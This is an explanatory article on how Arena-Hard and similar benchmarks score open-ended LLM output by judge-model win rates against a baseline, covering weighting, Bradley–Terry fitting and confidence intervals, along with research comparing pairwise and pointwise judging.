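# Scoring open-ended text by LLM-judged win rate against a baseline, as in Arena-Hard

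## Judging text that has no single right answer

Arena-Hard is a benchmark for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built it from 500 difficult requests that people had typed into a public chatbot site, most of them technical problems. For each request, another LLM (the judge) receives one answer from the model under test (the candidate) and one from a fixed comparison model (the baseline, or anchor in some papers), and outputs a verdict on which is better. The candidate's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie counting as half a win.

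The method exists because people often ask language models for open-ended text. A short program can grade a multiple-choice exam against an answer key, but there is no key for a summary, a story or a piece of advice, since many different texts would do the job well. Researchers are also studying such text more often. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, sorted 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and found that the share studying long free-form text rose from about 32% in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

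### Why counting shared words fails

News summaries show the difficulty in a small space. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, had several systems summarize recent articles. One of these, from the BBC, reported yet another delay to the full opening of a shared school campus in Omagh, Northern Ireland, this time to September 2026. Either of these invented sentences would summarize it acceptably:

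- A: "The full opening of the new campus in Omagh has slipped to September 2026."
- B: "Omagh must wait until September 2026 before its shared school site opens completely."

Suppose an evaluator takes A as the reference answer, meaning a text treated as correct or good, and grades B against it. Exact matching gives B zero, while word-overlap metrics give partial credit. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced the best-known such metric for summaries, which counts the words, word sequences and word pairs that a machine summary shares with summaries written by people. In its simplest form, the score is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference. A has 14 words and B shares three of them ("Omagh", "September", "2026"), so B scores 3/14, or 0.21. A copy of A with the year changed to 2028 is false but scores 13/14, or 0.93. Counting pairs of adjacent words widens the gap, because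 B shares one of A's 13 pairs and the false copy shares 12.

Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, make the same point with the Apollo 11 mission. A summary that sends the astronauts to Mars but otherwise keeps the reference's phrasing would outscore a correct one that writes "moon rocks" for "lunar samples". They suggest collecting several good references for each prompt, which helps with a one-sentence summary. But for open requests in general, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, it is hard to gather references diverse enough to cover all the valid answers. The same objection applies to newer metrics such as BERTScore, which compares learned representations of words instead of the words themselves.

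The failure also occurs in real rankings. Goyal and colleagues showed people three systems' summaries of 200 articles and asked which they liked best and least. People clearly preferred those by GPT-3, an early large language model, although its summaries scored about 7 points lower than those of earlier systems on ROUGE-L, the variant based on the longest shared word sequence. Until then, researchers had taken a gap of 5 points or more as a fair sign of what people would prefer. The older systems scored higher partly because they had learned from the datasets that supplied the references, and so wrote in the references' style.

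Overlap metrics agree with human ratings on some kinds of text but not others. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, compared 14 automatic metrics with human ratings on seven sets of summaries. On one set of news summaries, ROUGE-L had a respectable correlation of 0.55 with the ratings. On summaries of scientific papers, BLEU, a related metric designed for translation, had a correlation of −0.61 with rated accuracy, so higher scores tended to go to less accurate summaries. An evaluator who doesn't already know whether a metric tracks human ratings on a given kind of text can't rely on its score.

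### Scoring, comparing and checking

If matching words isn't enough, a person or a model has to judge the text. There are three basic ways to ask for a judgment.

Pointwise scoring grades one answer on its own, for example 7 out of 10. Pairwise judging compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one, usually allowing a tie. Checking against criteria breaks quality into stated requirements and assesses the answer on each. For the Omagh article, the requirements might be that the summary gives the new date, mentions the delay and adds nothing that isn't in the article. A and B would pass all three, but the copy with the wrong year would fail on the date. A pairwise comparison with A would show only that the copy was worse, not which requirement it failed.

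These approaches can be combined. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) treat three choices as separate: how many answers the evaluator judges at once, which criteria it uses, and whether it gets a reference answer. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, prompt the evaluator to give four pointwise scores from 1 to 5, for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and to justify each in a sentence or two. In Arena-Hard, the judge compares a pair of answers and gives a single overall preference, without a reference answer.

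### Why a model does the judging

For a long time people judged open-ended text, and many researchers still call human evaluation the gold standard. But it is slow and expensive, and a developer who wants to test a new version every few days cannot recruit a panel each time. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed using a strong language model instead, which can grade thousands of answers quickly and print its reasons next to each verdict. The proposal was persuasive because they found that verdicts from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time when ties were excluded, about as often as two people matched each other. Li and colleagues put the cost of running a model through Arena-Hard at about $20 and listed the cost of a human-voted ranking only as "very high".

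The use of LLM judges spread fast. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation and found that fewer than 1% used an LLM judge before 2023, compared with 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell only from 51% of papers to 43% over the study's six years. Mei and colleagues report a similar pattern. Among papers on long-form text, the share with human raters fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, but the number of long-form papers nearly doubled, from 446 to 872. LLM judges have taken on most of the growth in evaluation, but people still do much of it. Overlap metrics have hardly declined in use. About 95% of the papers in the survey by Yang and colleagues still report automatic metrics, with BLEU and ROUGE prominent among them.

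Only 16% of the 2025 papers that Yang and colleagues examined report checking an LLM judge against people. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before there was enough evidence to support them, taking for granted that judges can stand in for people, evaluate text capably, work at scale, and cost little. They also question human ratings as a standard for checking judges, because studies collect those ratings in inconsistent ways. Mei and colleagues support this criticism, finding that only around half of the papers they annotated included guidelines for the raters or justified the qualities being rated.

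### A baseline is not a reference answer

A baseline answer is easy to confuse with a reference answer, since both are compared with the candidate's answer. An evaluator uses a reference answer as a standard of correctness or quality, while a baseline answer is only an opponent. In the original Arena-Hard, the baseline answers came from GPT-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Nobody vetted them, so some may be wrong. If a request asks for a calculation and both models get it wrong, the candidate can still win by being clearer or making the smaller mistake. If both get it right, the candidate can still lose. A win therefore means that the judge preferred the candidate's answer to one particular model's answer, not that the candidate's answer was correct.

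Arena-Hard instructs the judge to work out its own solution before comparing answers, which gives it something to check them against, though that solution also comes from a model. In an early experiment on the effect of a reference solution, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 cases. When the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had produced separately beforehand, the errors fell to 3 of 20. Judges today are far better at mathematics, but only the second prompt still gives them a proposed right answer.

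The experiment also shows that a reference need not come from a person. Human-written text can be a poor reference. In XSum, a widely used collection of BBC articles, the "gold" summary is just the article's first sentence, which the dataset's builders removed from the article. Because references like these are poor, *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) used LLM-written summaries as references instead.

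Summarization researchers have often used a human-written reference as the baseline. The win rate is then easier to interpret than one against GPT-4-0314, because 50% means parity with a human writer rather than with a 2023 model. It still does not measure correctness. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported models that beat the human reference summaries of Reddit posts, so even then human text was not an upper limit on quality.

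The choice of judge also matters. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) collected over 94,000 LLM verdicts on pairs of one human and one machine summary. Nearly all the judges picked the machine summary more often when the two had fewer words in common. This may not mean that the machine summaries were better. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that human references were more informative and more faithful to the source, while LLM summaries did comparatively well on coherence and conciseness. A judge that gives weight to polish could therefore favour a machine summary even when it is less informative or less faithful.

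### Where Arena-Hard came from

Arena-Hard combines parts of four earlier evaluations. The research group LMSYS released an open chatbot called Vicuna in March 2023 and tested it on 80 questions against LLaMA, Alpaca, Bard and ChatGPT in turn. *Vicuna* (2023) explains that GPT-4 received two chatbots' answers in one prompt and gave each a score out of 10, so the test both compared and scored. LMSYS called the exercise "fun and non-scientific". MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced a few months later, has 80 two-turn questions, and in its standard form the judge scores each turn out of 10 without comparing it with another model's answer. AlpacaEval compares a candidate's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, which was OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in the first version and GPT-4 Turbo in the second, according to the project's documentation, *alpaca eval*. Chatbot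 Arena, now called Arena, also compares answers, but people do the judging and there is no fixed baseline. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), describes a public site that had by then gathered over 240,000 votes. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models chosen by the site, and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad"; *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the names appear only after the vote. Arena-Hard takes its requests from Chatbot Arena and, like AlpacaEval, has a judge compare each candidate with one baseline.

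### Why use one baseline

Matching every model with every other is the most thorough way to rank models by comparison, but it takes n(n − 1)/2 matchups for n models, or 231 for 22 models. If one of the 22 serves as the baseline and the rest are compared only with it, 21 matchups are enough. At Arena-Hard's roughly $20 per matchup, using a baseline costs about $420, while comparing every pair would cost about $4,600.

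Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version, which took 173,250 comparisons for each judge. Using one of the models as the baseline and comparing the other 21 with it takes 15,750. (The paper counts 16,500, which is 22 times 750.) The gap widens as a leaderboard grows, since a 23rd model adds 22 matchups to the full design and one to the baseline design. A fixed baseline also keeps old results usable. A model's raw win rate depends on its own answers, the baseline's answers and the judge, so adding a new model does not change the other models' scores.

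Pointwise scoring would require no more judgments, and it needs no baseline. But Zheng and colleagues argued that a judge grading answers one at a time may miss small differences between two good ones, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes. Comparing every candidate with one baseline is a compromise. The number of judgments grows only in proportion to the number of models, and the judge still sees two answers side by side. However, because one of those answers is always the baseline's, Arena-Hard ranks candidates without any judge comparing them directly with each other.

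## How Arena-Hard turns pairs of answers into a score

Every candidate answers the same fixed set of prompts. A weighting rule converts the judge's verdicts into wins, and a statistical model converts the wins into a percentage with a confidence interval. Because of the weighting, a candidate can score 60% without winning 60% of its comparisons, or even after losing most of them.

### Choosing the prompts

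Li and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. Many of these prompts are too easy or too vague to show which of two models is better, so the team wrote BenchBuilder, an automated procedure that searches a large collection for varied, demanding prompts.

The procedure sorts prompts by topic to get variety, as LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes. An OpenAI model converted each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar numbers. Two standard algorithms then shortened the lists (UMAP) and grouped prompts with similar numbers (HDBSCAN). GPT-4 Turbo summarized each group. This produced more than 4,000 topics.

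To find demanding prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo checked them against seven criteria and gave each prompt one point for every criterion it met:

- Specificity: the prompt asks for a particular output.
- Domain knowledge: it covers one or more specialist fields.
- Complexity: it has several parts, variables or levels of reasoning.
- Problem-solving: the model has to work something out.
- Creativity: the approach takes some invention.
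- Technical accuracy: the answer has to be technically correct.
- Real-world application: the prompt relates to a practical use.

A topic's score was the average score of its prompts. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while one called "Design Styles and Influences" scored low. LMSYS kept 250 topics that averaged at least 6 out of 7 and drew two prompts at random from each, which gave it 500 prompts, or one in every 400 it started with.

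These criteria favour technical work. A request to summarize the article about the Omagh campus is specific and practical, but it needs no specialist knowledge and little problem-solving, so it could not score 6. Most requests for a poem would also score below 6 for the same reasons. A high score on the original Arena-Hard is therefore only indirect evidence that a model writes good summaries or stories.

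The sampling also doesn't account for how often people ask about each topic, since common and rare topics supply two prompts each. Each test is a single exchange, so candidates never face a follow-up question.

LMSYS tested whether prompts that meet more of the criteria are better at separating stronger models from weaker ones. It took 50 prompts at each score level, collected answers from GPT-4 and the weaker Llama 70B, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge them. GPT-4 won more often on the prompts that met more criteria. The trend was similar for Claude Sonnet against Claude Haiku and for Mistral Large against Mixtral. Selecting prompts this way therefore widens the gaps between models, at least when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge. But GPT-4 Turbo had also helped to score the prompts, and LMSYS acknowledges that using language models to select them could have introduced bias.

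### What the judge reads and writes

For each of the 500 prompts, the judge receives the two models' answers, labelled A and B, with a fixed set of instructions.

Li and colleagues' instructions tell the judge to do the following, in this order:

1. Write its own answer to the prompt.
2. Compare both answers with its own, and identify and correct any mistakes.
3. Consider whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise.
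4. Consider creativity and novelty, where the prompt calls for them.
5. Look for important information that the answers leave out.
6. Explain its reasoning and finish with one of five labels: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, the two are about the same, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better.

The instructions also define a helpful answer as one that responds correctly to the prompt or follows its instructions. If the prompt is ambiguous, asking the user for clarification counts as more helpful than guessing. A candidate can therefore win a comparison by asking a good question, even though nobody will reply to it. An answer is relevant if every part of it bears on the request, and concise if it is clear and not wordy.

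The judge's own answer is less independent than the solutions in Zheng and colleagues' mathematics experiment, which were produced separately. An Arena-Hard judge has both answers in its input when it writes its own, so it may repeat a persuasive mistake from one of them instead of exposing it.

The instructions don't say how much each quality should count. If A is thorough but has a small error, and B is correct but leaves something out, the judge has to decide which fault is worse. Two judges could weigh the qualities differently and both be following the prompt. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) wrote alternative instructions that put the accuracy of technical claims, code and calculations ahead of helpfulness.

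Only the label affects the score. A program extracts it from the end of the judge's output and ignores the explanation, which the project stores and anyone can read. Extraction seldom fails with a capable judge. In Yorke's main experiment, 16,996 of 17,000 calls returned a usable label.

### Judging each pair twice

Language models can favour an answer because of its position, so the judge sees every pair in both orders. The project's viewer on Hugging Face labels the two rounds "game 1" and "game 2". In game 1 the baseline's answer is A and the candidate's is B, and in game 2 they are swapped. With 500 prompts, each candidate receives 1,000 verdicts.

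Suppose the judge can't tell two answers apart and slightly prefers whichever comes first. The candidate then slightly loses game 1 and slightly wins game 2. These results average out to a tie, which is what two equally good answers should get.

The two verdicts don't always cancel out. The judge might call the candidate slightly worse in game 1 and significantly better in game 2. Arena-Hard adds each verdict to the total with its own weight, rather than merging the two into one result for the prompt. The win is the stronger verdict, so the pair favours the candidate.

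For a study of individual verdicts, Yorke needed a single outcome per prompt. Yorke coded the five labels from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring the candidate, and averaged the two games. Any positive average counts as a win, so a tie in one order and a slight preference for the candidate in the other, which average 0.5, count as a win.

### Turning verdicts into a win rate

Under Arena-Hard's scoring, as Yorke describes it, a model earns three wins when the judge strongly prefers its answer, one win when the judge slightly prefers it, and half a win when the two answers tie. A plain win rate counts all wins equally. The table compares Arena-Hard's scoring with two other ways to score the same five labels.

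| Verdict on the candidate | Arena-Hard: wins out of games | Plain win rate: wins out of games | Equally spaced scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 out of 3 | 1 out of 1 | 1 |
| Slightly better | 1 out of 1 | 1 out of 1 | 0.75 |
| About the same | 0.5 out of 1 | 0.5 out of 1 | 0.5 |
| Slightly worse | 0 out of 1 | 0 out of 1 | 0.25 |
| Significantly worse | 0 out of 3 | 0 out of 1 | 0 |

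Let S and s be the numbers of strong and slight wins, t the number of ties, and L and l the numbers of strong and slight losses. The weighted win rate is then

w = (3S + s + t/2) / (3S + s + t + l + 3L).

A candidate with one strong win and two slight losses has three weighted wins out of five, so w is 60%. Its plain win rate is one out of three, or 33%. On the equally spaced scale, it averages (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3, or 50%. The scoring rule therefore determines whether this candidate is ahead of the baseline, behind it or level with it.

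LMSYS uses the weighting so that a big loss lowers a model's score more than a small one, and it reports that this helps to separate models. The idea is sensible, because a big loss often means that an answer is wrong, while a small one may only mean that it is less tidy. But the weight of three is a convention, and with a weight of two, the candidate in the example would score 50%.

The weighting has no effect when there are no ties and the same share of wins and losses are strong. Suppose a candidate wins 60% of its comparisons and loses the rest, and half of the wins and half of the losses are strong. Counting each strong verdict three times doubles both totals, so the score stays at 60%. The score differs from the plain win rate only when a larger share of one side's wins are strong, or when there are ties, which carry less weight than strong verdicts.

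Some prompts also count for more than others. A prompt adds six games to the total if the judge gives a strong verdict in both orders, but only two if both verdicts are ties. The score depends on how often the judge uses the strong labels, and a judge that never used them would produce the plain win rate. LMSYS compared GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as judges and found that Claude called an answer significantly better much less often. Claude tended to treat errors in code and mathematics as minor, while GPT-4 Turbo marked answers down heavily for them.

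Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, titled with the benchmark's full name, lists average results for 72 models on the equally spaced scale, based on GPT-4's verdicts against the original baseline. These averages show how much the rule matters in practice. GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version, which LMSYS scored at 82.6%, averages 0.685 on this scale. Claude 3 Sonnet goes from 46.8% to 0.491. The gap between them shrinks from about 36 points to 19, largely because a slight win earns 0.75 instead of full credit. A model that slightly won every comparison would score 100% under Arena-Hard's rule and 75% under this one.

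The rule can also change the order of models that are almost level. Li and colleagues list the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 79.3% and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at 79.2%. On the equally spaced scale, GPT-4o leads by 0.668 to 0.666. Both leads are smaller than the uncertainty in these scores, which is about two points either way. Yorke scored a set of comparisons under both rules and reached the same conclusions. The weighting has a large effect on the gaps between models' scores, but less effect on which of two clearly different models ranks higher.

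### What the Bradley–Terry model adds

After weighting the verdicts, Arena-Hard fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor a strength and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two strengths. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the strengths of two models, the chance that model 1 beats model 2 is

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − θ₂)).

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger model about a 73% chance. These chances depend only on the difference in strength, so adding the same number to every strength doesn't change them. One model's strength therefore has to be set arbitrarily, and the natural choice is to set the baseline's to 0.

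LMSYS took the Bradley–Terry model from Chatbot Arena, where language models face many different opponents. A language model that has mostly met weak opponents will have an inflated win rate, and Bradley–Terry corrects for this by estimating all the strengths together. Arena-Hard doesn't need this correction because every candidate faces the same opponent on the same prompts.

The algebra confirms this. Suppose a candidate has W weighted wins in N weighted games. With the baseline at 0, its chance of winning a game is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The fitting procedure looks for the strength that makes the observed results most probable, which means maximizing

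W ln p + (N − W) ln(1 − p).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives W/p = (N − W)/(1 − p), and so p = W/N. That is the weighted win rate w. Solving for the strength gives

θ = ln(w / (1 − w)).

A candidate's strength rises with its weighted win rate w, so both give the same ranking. LMSYS then converts each strength back into a chance of beating the baseline, which returns w.

Arena-Hard compares each candidate only with the baseline, so a candidate's estimated strength depends only on its own comparisons. Fitting all models' comparisons together therefore leaves it unchanged. LMSYS says the joint fit proved more stable than using only the win rate against the baseline. If so, the gain must have come from some other part of the calculation.

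The model does add something in two situations. The first is when the fit includes other variables. For example, Arena-Hard's optional style control estimates the effect of answer length and formatting from all the candidates' games at once, so one candidate's results can influence another's score.

The other is when someone wants to predict a matchup that never took place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 79.3% against GPT-4-0314 gives it a strength of ln(0.793/0.207), or 1.34. Claude 3 Sonnet's 46.8% gives ln(0.468/0.532), or −0.13. The formula converts the difference, 1.47, into a chance of about 81% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would win a direct comparison. This prediction relies on the assumption that a single number captures how each model would do against any opponent. Because the wins are weighted, it also doesn't mean that the judge would prefer Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer on 81% of prompts.

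The same gap in percentage points represents a larger difference in strength near the top of the scale than near the middle. Candidates at 50% and 52% differ in strength by 0.08, which predicts a 52 to 48 result between them. Candidates at 95% and 97% differ by 0.53, which predicts 63 to 37. Differences near the top are also harder to measure, because they depend on the few comparisons that the candidates fail to win. At exactly 100%, the estimated strength is infinite.

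Some tools report strengths on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. They multiply θ by 400/ln 10, or about 174. The gap of 1.47 between the two Claude models becomes 256 Elo points, and the predicted result stays the same.

### The interval around the score

A different sample of comparisons would have given a somewhat different score. Arena-Hard uses the bootstrap to estimate how much the score would vary. Each round draws comparisons at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, and then recomputes the score. LMSYS runs 100 rounds and reports a 95% confidence interval from the spread of the results. In its April 2024 results, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 46.8%, with an interval from 44.7% to 49.0%.

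With only 100 rounds, each end of the interval depends on the two or three most extreme results, so the ends are slightly uncertain. More rounds would fix this with little extra computation, because they require no new verdicts, and Yorke uses 20,000.

A more serious problem is that the two verdicts on a prompt are not independent. They concern the same two answers, so they will often agree, and an interval that treats 1,000 verdicts as separate observations overstates how much information there is. Yorke avoids this by resampling prompts and keeping all of each prompt's verdicts together.

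The published intervals seem somewhat narrow. If all 1,000 verdicts were independent wins or losses with equal weight, Claude 3 Sonnet's score of 46.8% would have a margin of about 3.1 points on each side. The published margins are 2.1 and 2.2, about what 2,000 independent results would give. Ties could account for part of the difference, since they vary less than wins and losses. Weighting could also narrow the intervals if the calculation resamples a strong verdict as three separate wins, because one decision by the judge would then count as three pieces of evidence.

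The bootstrap reuses the existing answers and verdicts, so its interval also doesn't account for how the score might change if the candidate generated new answers or a different judge compared the answers.

LMSYS's table lists the baseline, GPT-4-0314, at 50.0% with an interval of −0.0 to +0.0. This score comes from a definition, not a measurement. The baseline's strength is defined as 0 in the original data and in every bootstrap round, and a model has a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent. If LMSYS had expressed the same results relative to Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Sonnet would have had the zero-width interval and GPT-4-0314 would have had an ordinary one.

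The baseline's answers still introduce uncertainty, despite the zero. GPT-4-0314 wrote one answer to each prompt, and some of those answers are better than others. An unusually poor one helps every candidate on that prompt. It therefore makes sense to compare two candidates by drawing the same prompts for both in each round and looking at the difference in their scores. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap ignores the fact that both candidates were compared with the same baseline answers.

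### Version 2.0

The project released a second version, Arena-Hard-v2.0-Preview, in 2025. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*, a summary of the code repository, lists 500 new hard prompts and a separate set of 250 creative-writing prompts. According to Yorke, the hard set consists of 253 coding and 247 mathematics prompts, and its baseline is o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025.

A score of 50% means parity with GPT-4-0314 on the original benchmark but with o3-mini on the hard prompts of version 2.0, because the baseline changed. The prompts and the judge also changed, so scores from the two versions can't be compared directly.

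Arena-Hard has two standard judges. Yorke notes that the project's documentation lists Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official configuration, but says people who rely on OpenAI's service can use GPT-4.1 instead. In the version of the code that Yorke ran, the default judge was GPT-4.1, so someone who installs the software and keeps the default settings may get scores from a different judge than the official one.

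Yorke also tested whether an outsider can reproduce a published score. Yorke used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model in the same family, against those of o3-mini. Yorke then scored these verdicts together with the project's published judgments of 27 other models, using the same weighted wins and style control as Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 mini scored 48.0%, with a 90% interval from 46.3% to 50.3%. The published score is 48.6%, so the overall score is reproducible.

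The scoring rule still matters for a matchup this close. Yorke later ran the same judge on the same answers three more times and scored the verdicts more simply, on an equally spaced scale without style control. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, slightly ahead of o3-mini, whereas it is slightly behind under the official scoring.

Creative-writing scores need particular care because researchers have used different setups under the same name. *SPARD* (2026), a paper on training language models, reports win rates on the creative-writing prompts with GPT-4o as the judge and OpenAI's o1 as the baseline. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses an "Arena Hard v2.0" rubric with no baseline. Its judge rates each answer on its own from 1 to 10 for creativity, relevance and language quality, so the resulting scores are not win rates. The Arena-Hard project's own judgment files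 record the baseline next to each pair of verdicts, so readers can look up which baseline was used for any official score.

Version 2.0 appears to be the latest set. The project's viewer labels it the newest, and the *Arena-Hard-Auto* page from LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, dates the last dataset update to May 1, 2025. The 2024 version is also still in use. EvalScope's *arena hard*, part of a toolkit for running benchmarks, compares candidates with GPT-4-0314, uses a GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023 as the default judge, and doesn't support style control.

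## Why comparison is used for summaries and other generated text

The argument for comparing generated texts, instead of scoring them one at a time, has four premises:

1. Good summaries and articles differ too much for a single answer key.
2. Saying which of two texts is better is easier than giving each a number, and judges do it more consistently.
3. Absolute scores bunch together and drift from one judge to another.
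4. Developers usually want to know whether a new version beats the old one.

Generated text such as a summary has no answer key to match against, but a judge can still score it. Judges compare ordinary texts more accurately than they score them, but their comparisons are less accurate when a bad text looks impressive. Evaluators can partly correct for scores that bunch together or drift. A developer who wants to know whether a new version of a model beats the old one should use the old version as the baseline, which Arena-Hard doesn't do.

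### How summarization research came to use win rates

Summarization researchers used win rates before language models were good enough to judge. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI hired people to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. It trained one model to predict their choices, then trained a summarizer to write summaries that model rated highly. The main result was how often people preferred the summarizer's summaries to those the posts' authors wrote. A summarizer with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, while one ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries won 43%.

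The trained summarizers also wrote longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their win rates by about 5 points, but the largest summarizer still won about 65% of the time.

The OpenAI team avoided training on CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles, because very simple methods do well on it. The team's raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary, so matching the reference summaries would be a low standard.

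The team also asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 7. The largest summarizer received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the authors' summaries. Both results favour the summarizer, but only the ratings show that more than half of its summaries scored below 7.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) kept the Reddit posts and the human-written baseline but used GPT-4 as the judge. The paper introduced DPO, a simpler way to train a model on people's choices, and compared it with PPO, the method OpenAI had used. Against the Reddit references, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. On CNN/DailyMail news articles, which neither model had trained on, both models won less than half of their comparisons with the references, 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

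In the same paper, the wording of the judge's prompt changed the winner when GPT-4 compared DPO's summaries with PPO's. When the only criterion was which one better summarized the important points, GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time. When the prompt added conciseness as a criterion, DPO's share rose to 54%. People chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time, so the paper used the second prompt for its main results.

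### What the lack of an answer key rules out

The two Omagh summaries showed why matching words fails, and longer texts leave more room for good answers to differ. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models incomplete records, such as a company's quarterly filing or the facts of a server failure, and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. Each case came from a finished expert document, so the researchers could have graded models on whether they reached the expert's hypotheses, but they chose not to because the same facts can support several reasonable lines of inquiry.

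Instead, they entered the hypotheses drawn from the expert documents as an anonymous competitor. They came fourth out of 16, with a win rate of 57.8%, behind two Claude models and GPT-5.4. If the expert hypotheses had been used as an answer key, those three models would have lost marks for every good hypothesis the expert hadn't written down.

This is an argument against grading by match, but a judge can still score a text without a reference, or treat a reference as one good example. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested judges that scored single answers from 1 to 5, and checked how often the higher score went to the answer people preferred. On pairs of summaries, 11 open models averaged 60.8% without a reference and 67.4% with one. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 averaged 71.5% without a reference and 72.6% with one. A reference can help a weaker judge even when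 many other answers would be acceptable. Summaries were the hardest of the five test sets for these judges.

### Is comparing easier than scoring?

Researchers commonly assume that LLM judges are more reliable when they compare two texts than when they score each one separately. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes pairwise verdicts as generally more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgment. Testing this requires giving the same judge the same texts under both methods.

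Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, tested both scoring and comparison with small open models as judges. Their main dataset has 100 passages with 16 machine-written summaries each, all with human ratings. For scoring, the judge rated one summary from 1 to 10 on a quality such as coherence. For comparison, it read two summaries of the same passage and chose the better one on that quality. They then ranked the summaries by score or by share of comparisons won, and measured how well each ranking correlated with the human ranking.

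They also tried a better scoring method, G-Eval, which gives the judge detailed instructions and averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge assigns a probability of 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the score is 4.4. The table shows the correlations for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Quality | Simple scoring | G-Eval scoring | Comparing |
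|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Consistency with the passage | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Fluency | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Relevance | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Comparison beat simple scoring by a wide margin. But the G-Eval scoring method closed most of the gap on consistency and relevance, and did better than comparison on coherence. Much of comparison's apparent advantage came from the weak prompt used for simple scoring.

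Comparison also benefited from far more judgments. Comparing 16 summaries with each other in both orders takes 240 judgments, while scoring them takes 16. In a design like Arena-Hard's, each summary would get only two judgments, both against the baseline, which is too few to rank 16 summaries of one passage finely. On single comparisons, the models agreed with the human ratings roughly 60% to 80% of the time.

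The advantage can also disappear when the aim is to rank systems instead of individual texts. Liusie and colleagues tested this on summaries of 179 podcasts. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as judge, scoring was nearly useless for ranking the summaries of one podcast, with a correlation of 0.03, while comparison reached 0.37. But the two methods were about equally good at ranking the systems that wrote the summaries, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.88, because averaging over many podcasts removed most of the noise in the scores. The larger Llama 2 still ranked systems better by comparison, with a correlation of 0.97 against 0.80 for scoring.

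Comparison sometimes did worse than scoring. One 3-billion-parameter model judged whether sentences generated from structured facts had the right meaning. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.39 when it scored the sentences and 0.13 when it compared them.

Later work suggests that the benefit of comparison comes from seeing a second text, whether or not the judge gives numerical scores. *MENLO* (2025) tested how well models judge whether responses in 47 languages read like a native speaker's. Scoring two responses side by side, rather than each alone, improved judges' accuracy at picking the preferred response by up to 18%. Showing the judge some already-scored examples helped much less. A good competing answer apparently gives the judge a better idea of what to expect than a few examples do.

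### When the worse text looks better

A second text can also distract the judge. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested judges on 319 pairs designed to mislead them. In each pair, one answer follows the user's instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. They also tested the same judges on 358 ordinary pairs from chat benchmarks. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

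| Judge | Misleading pairs, scoring | Misleading pairs, comparing | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
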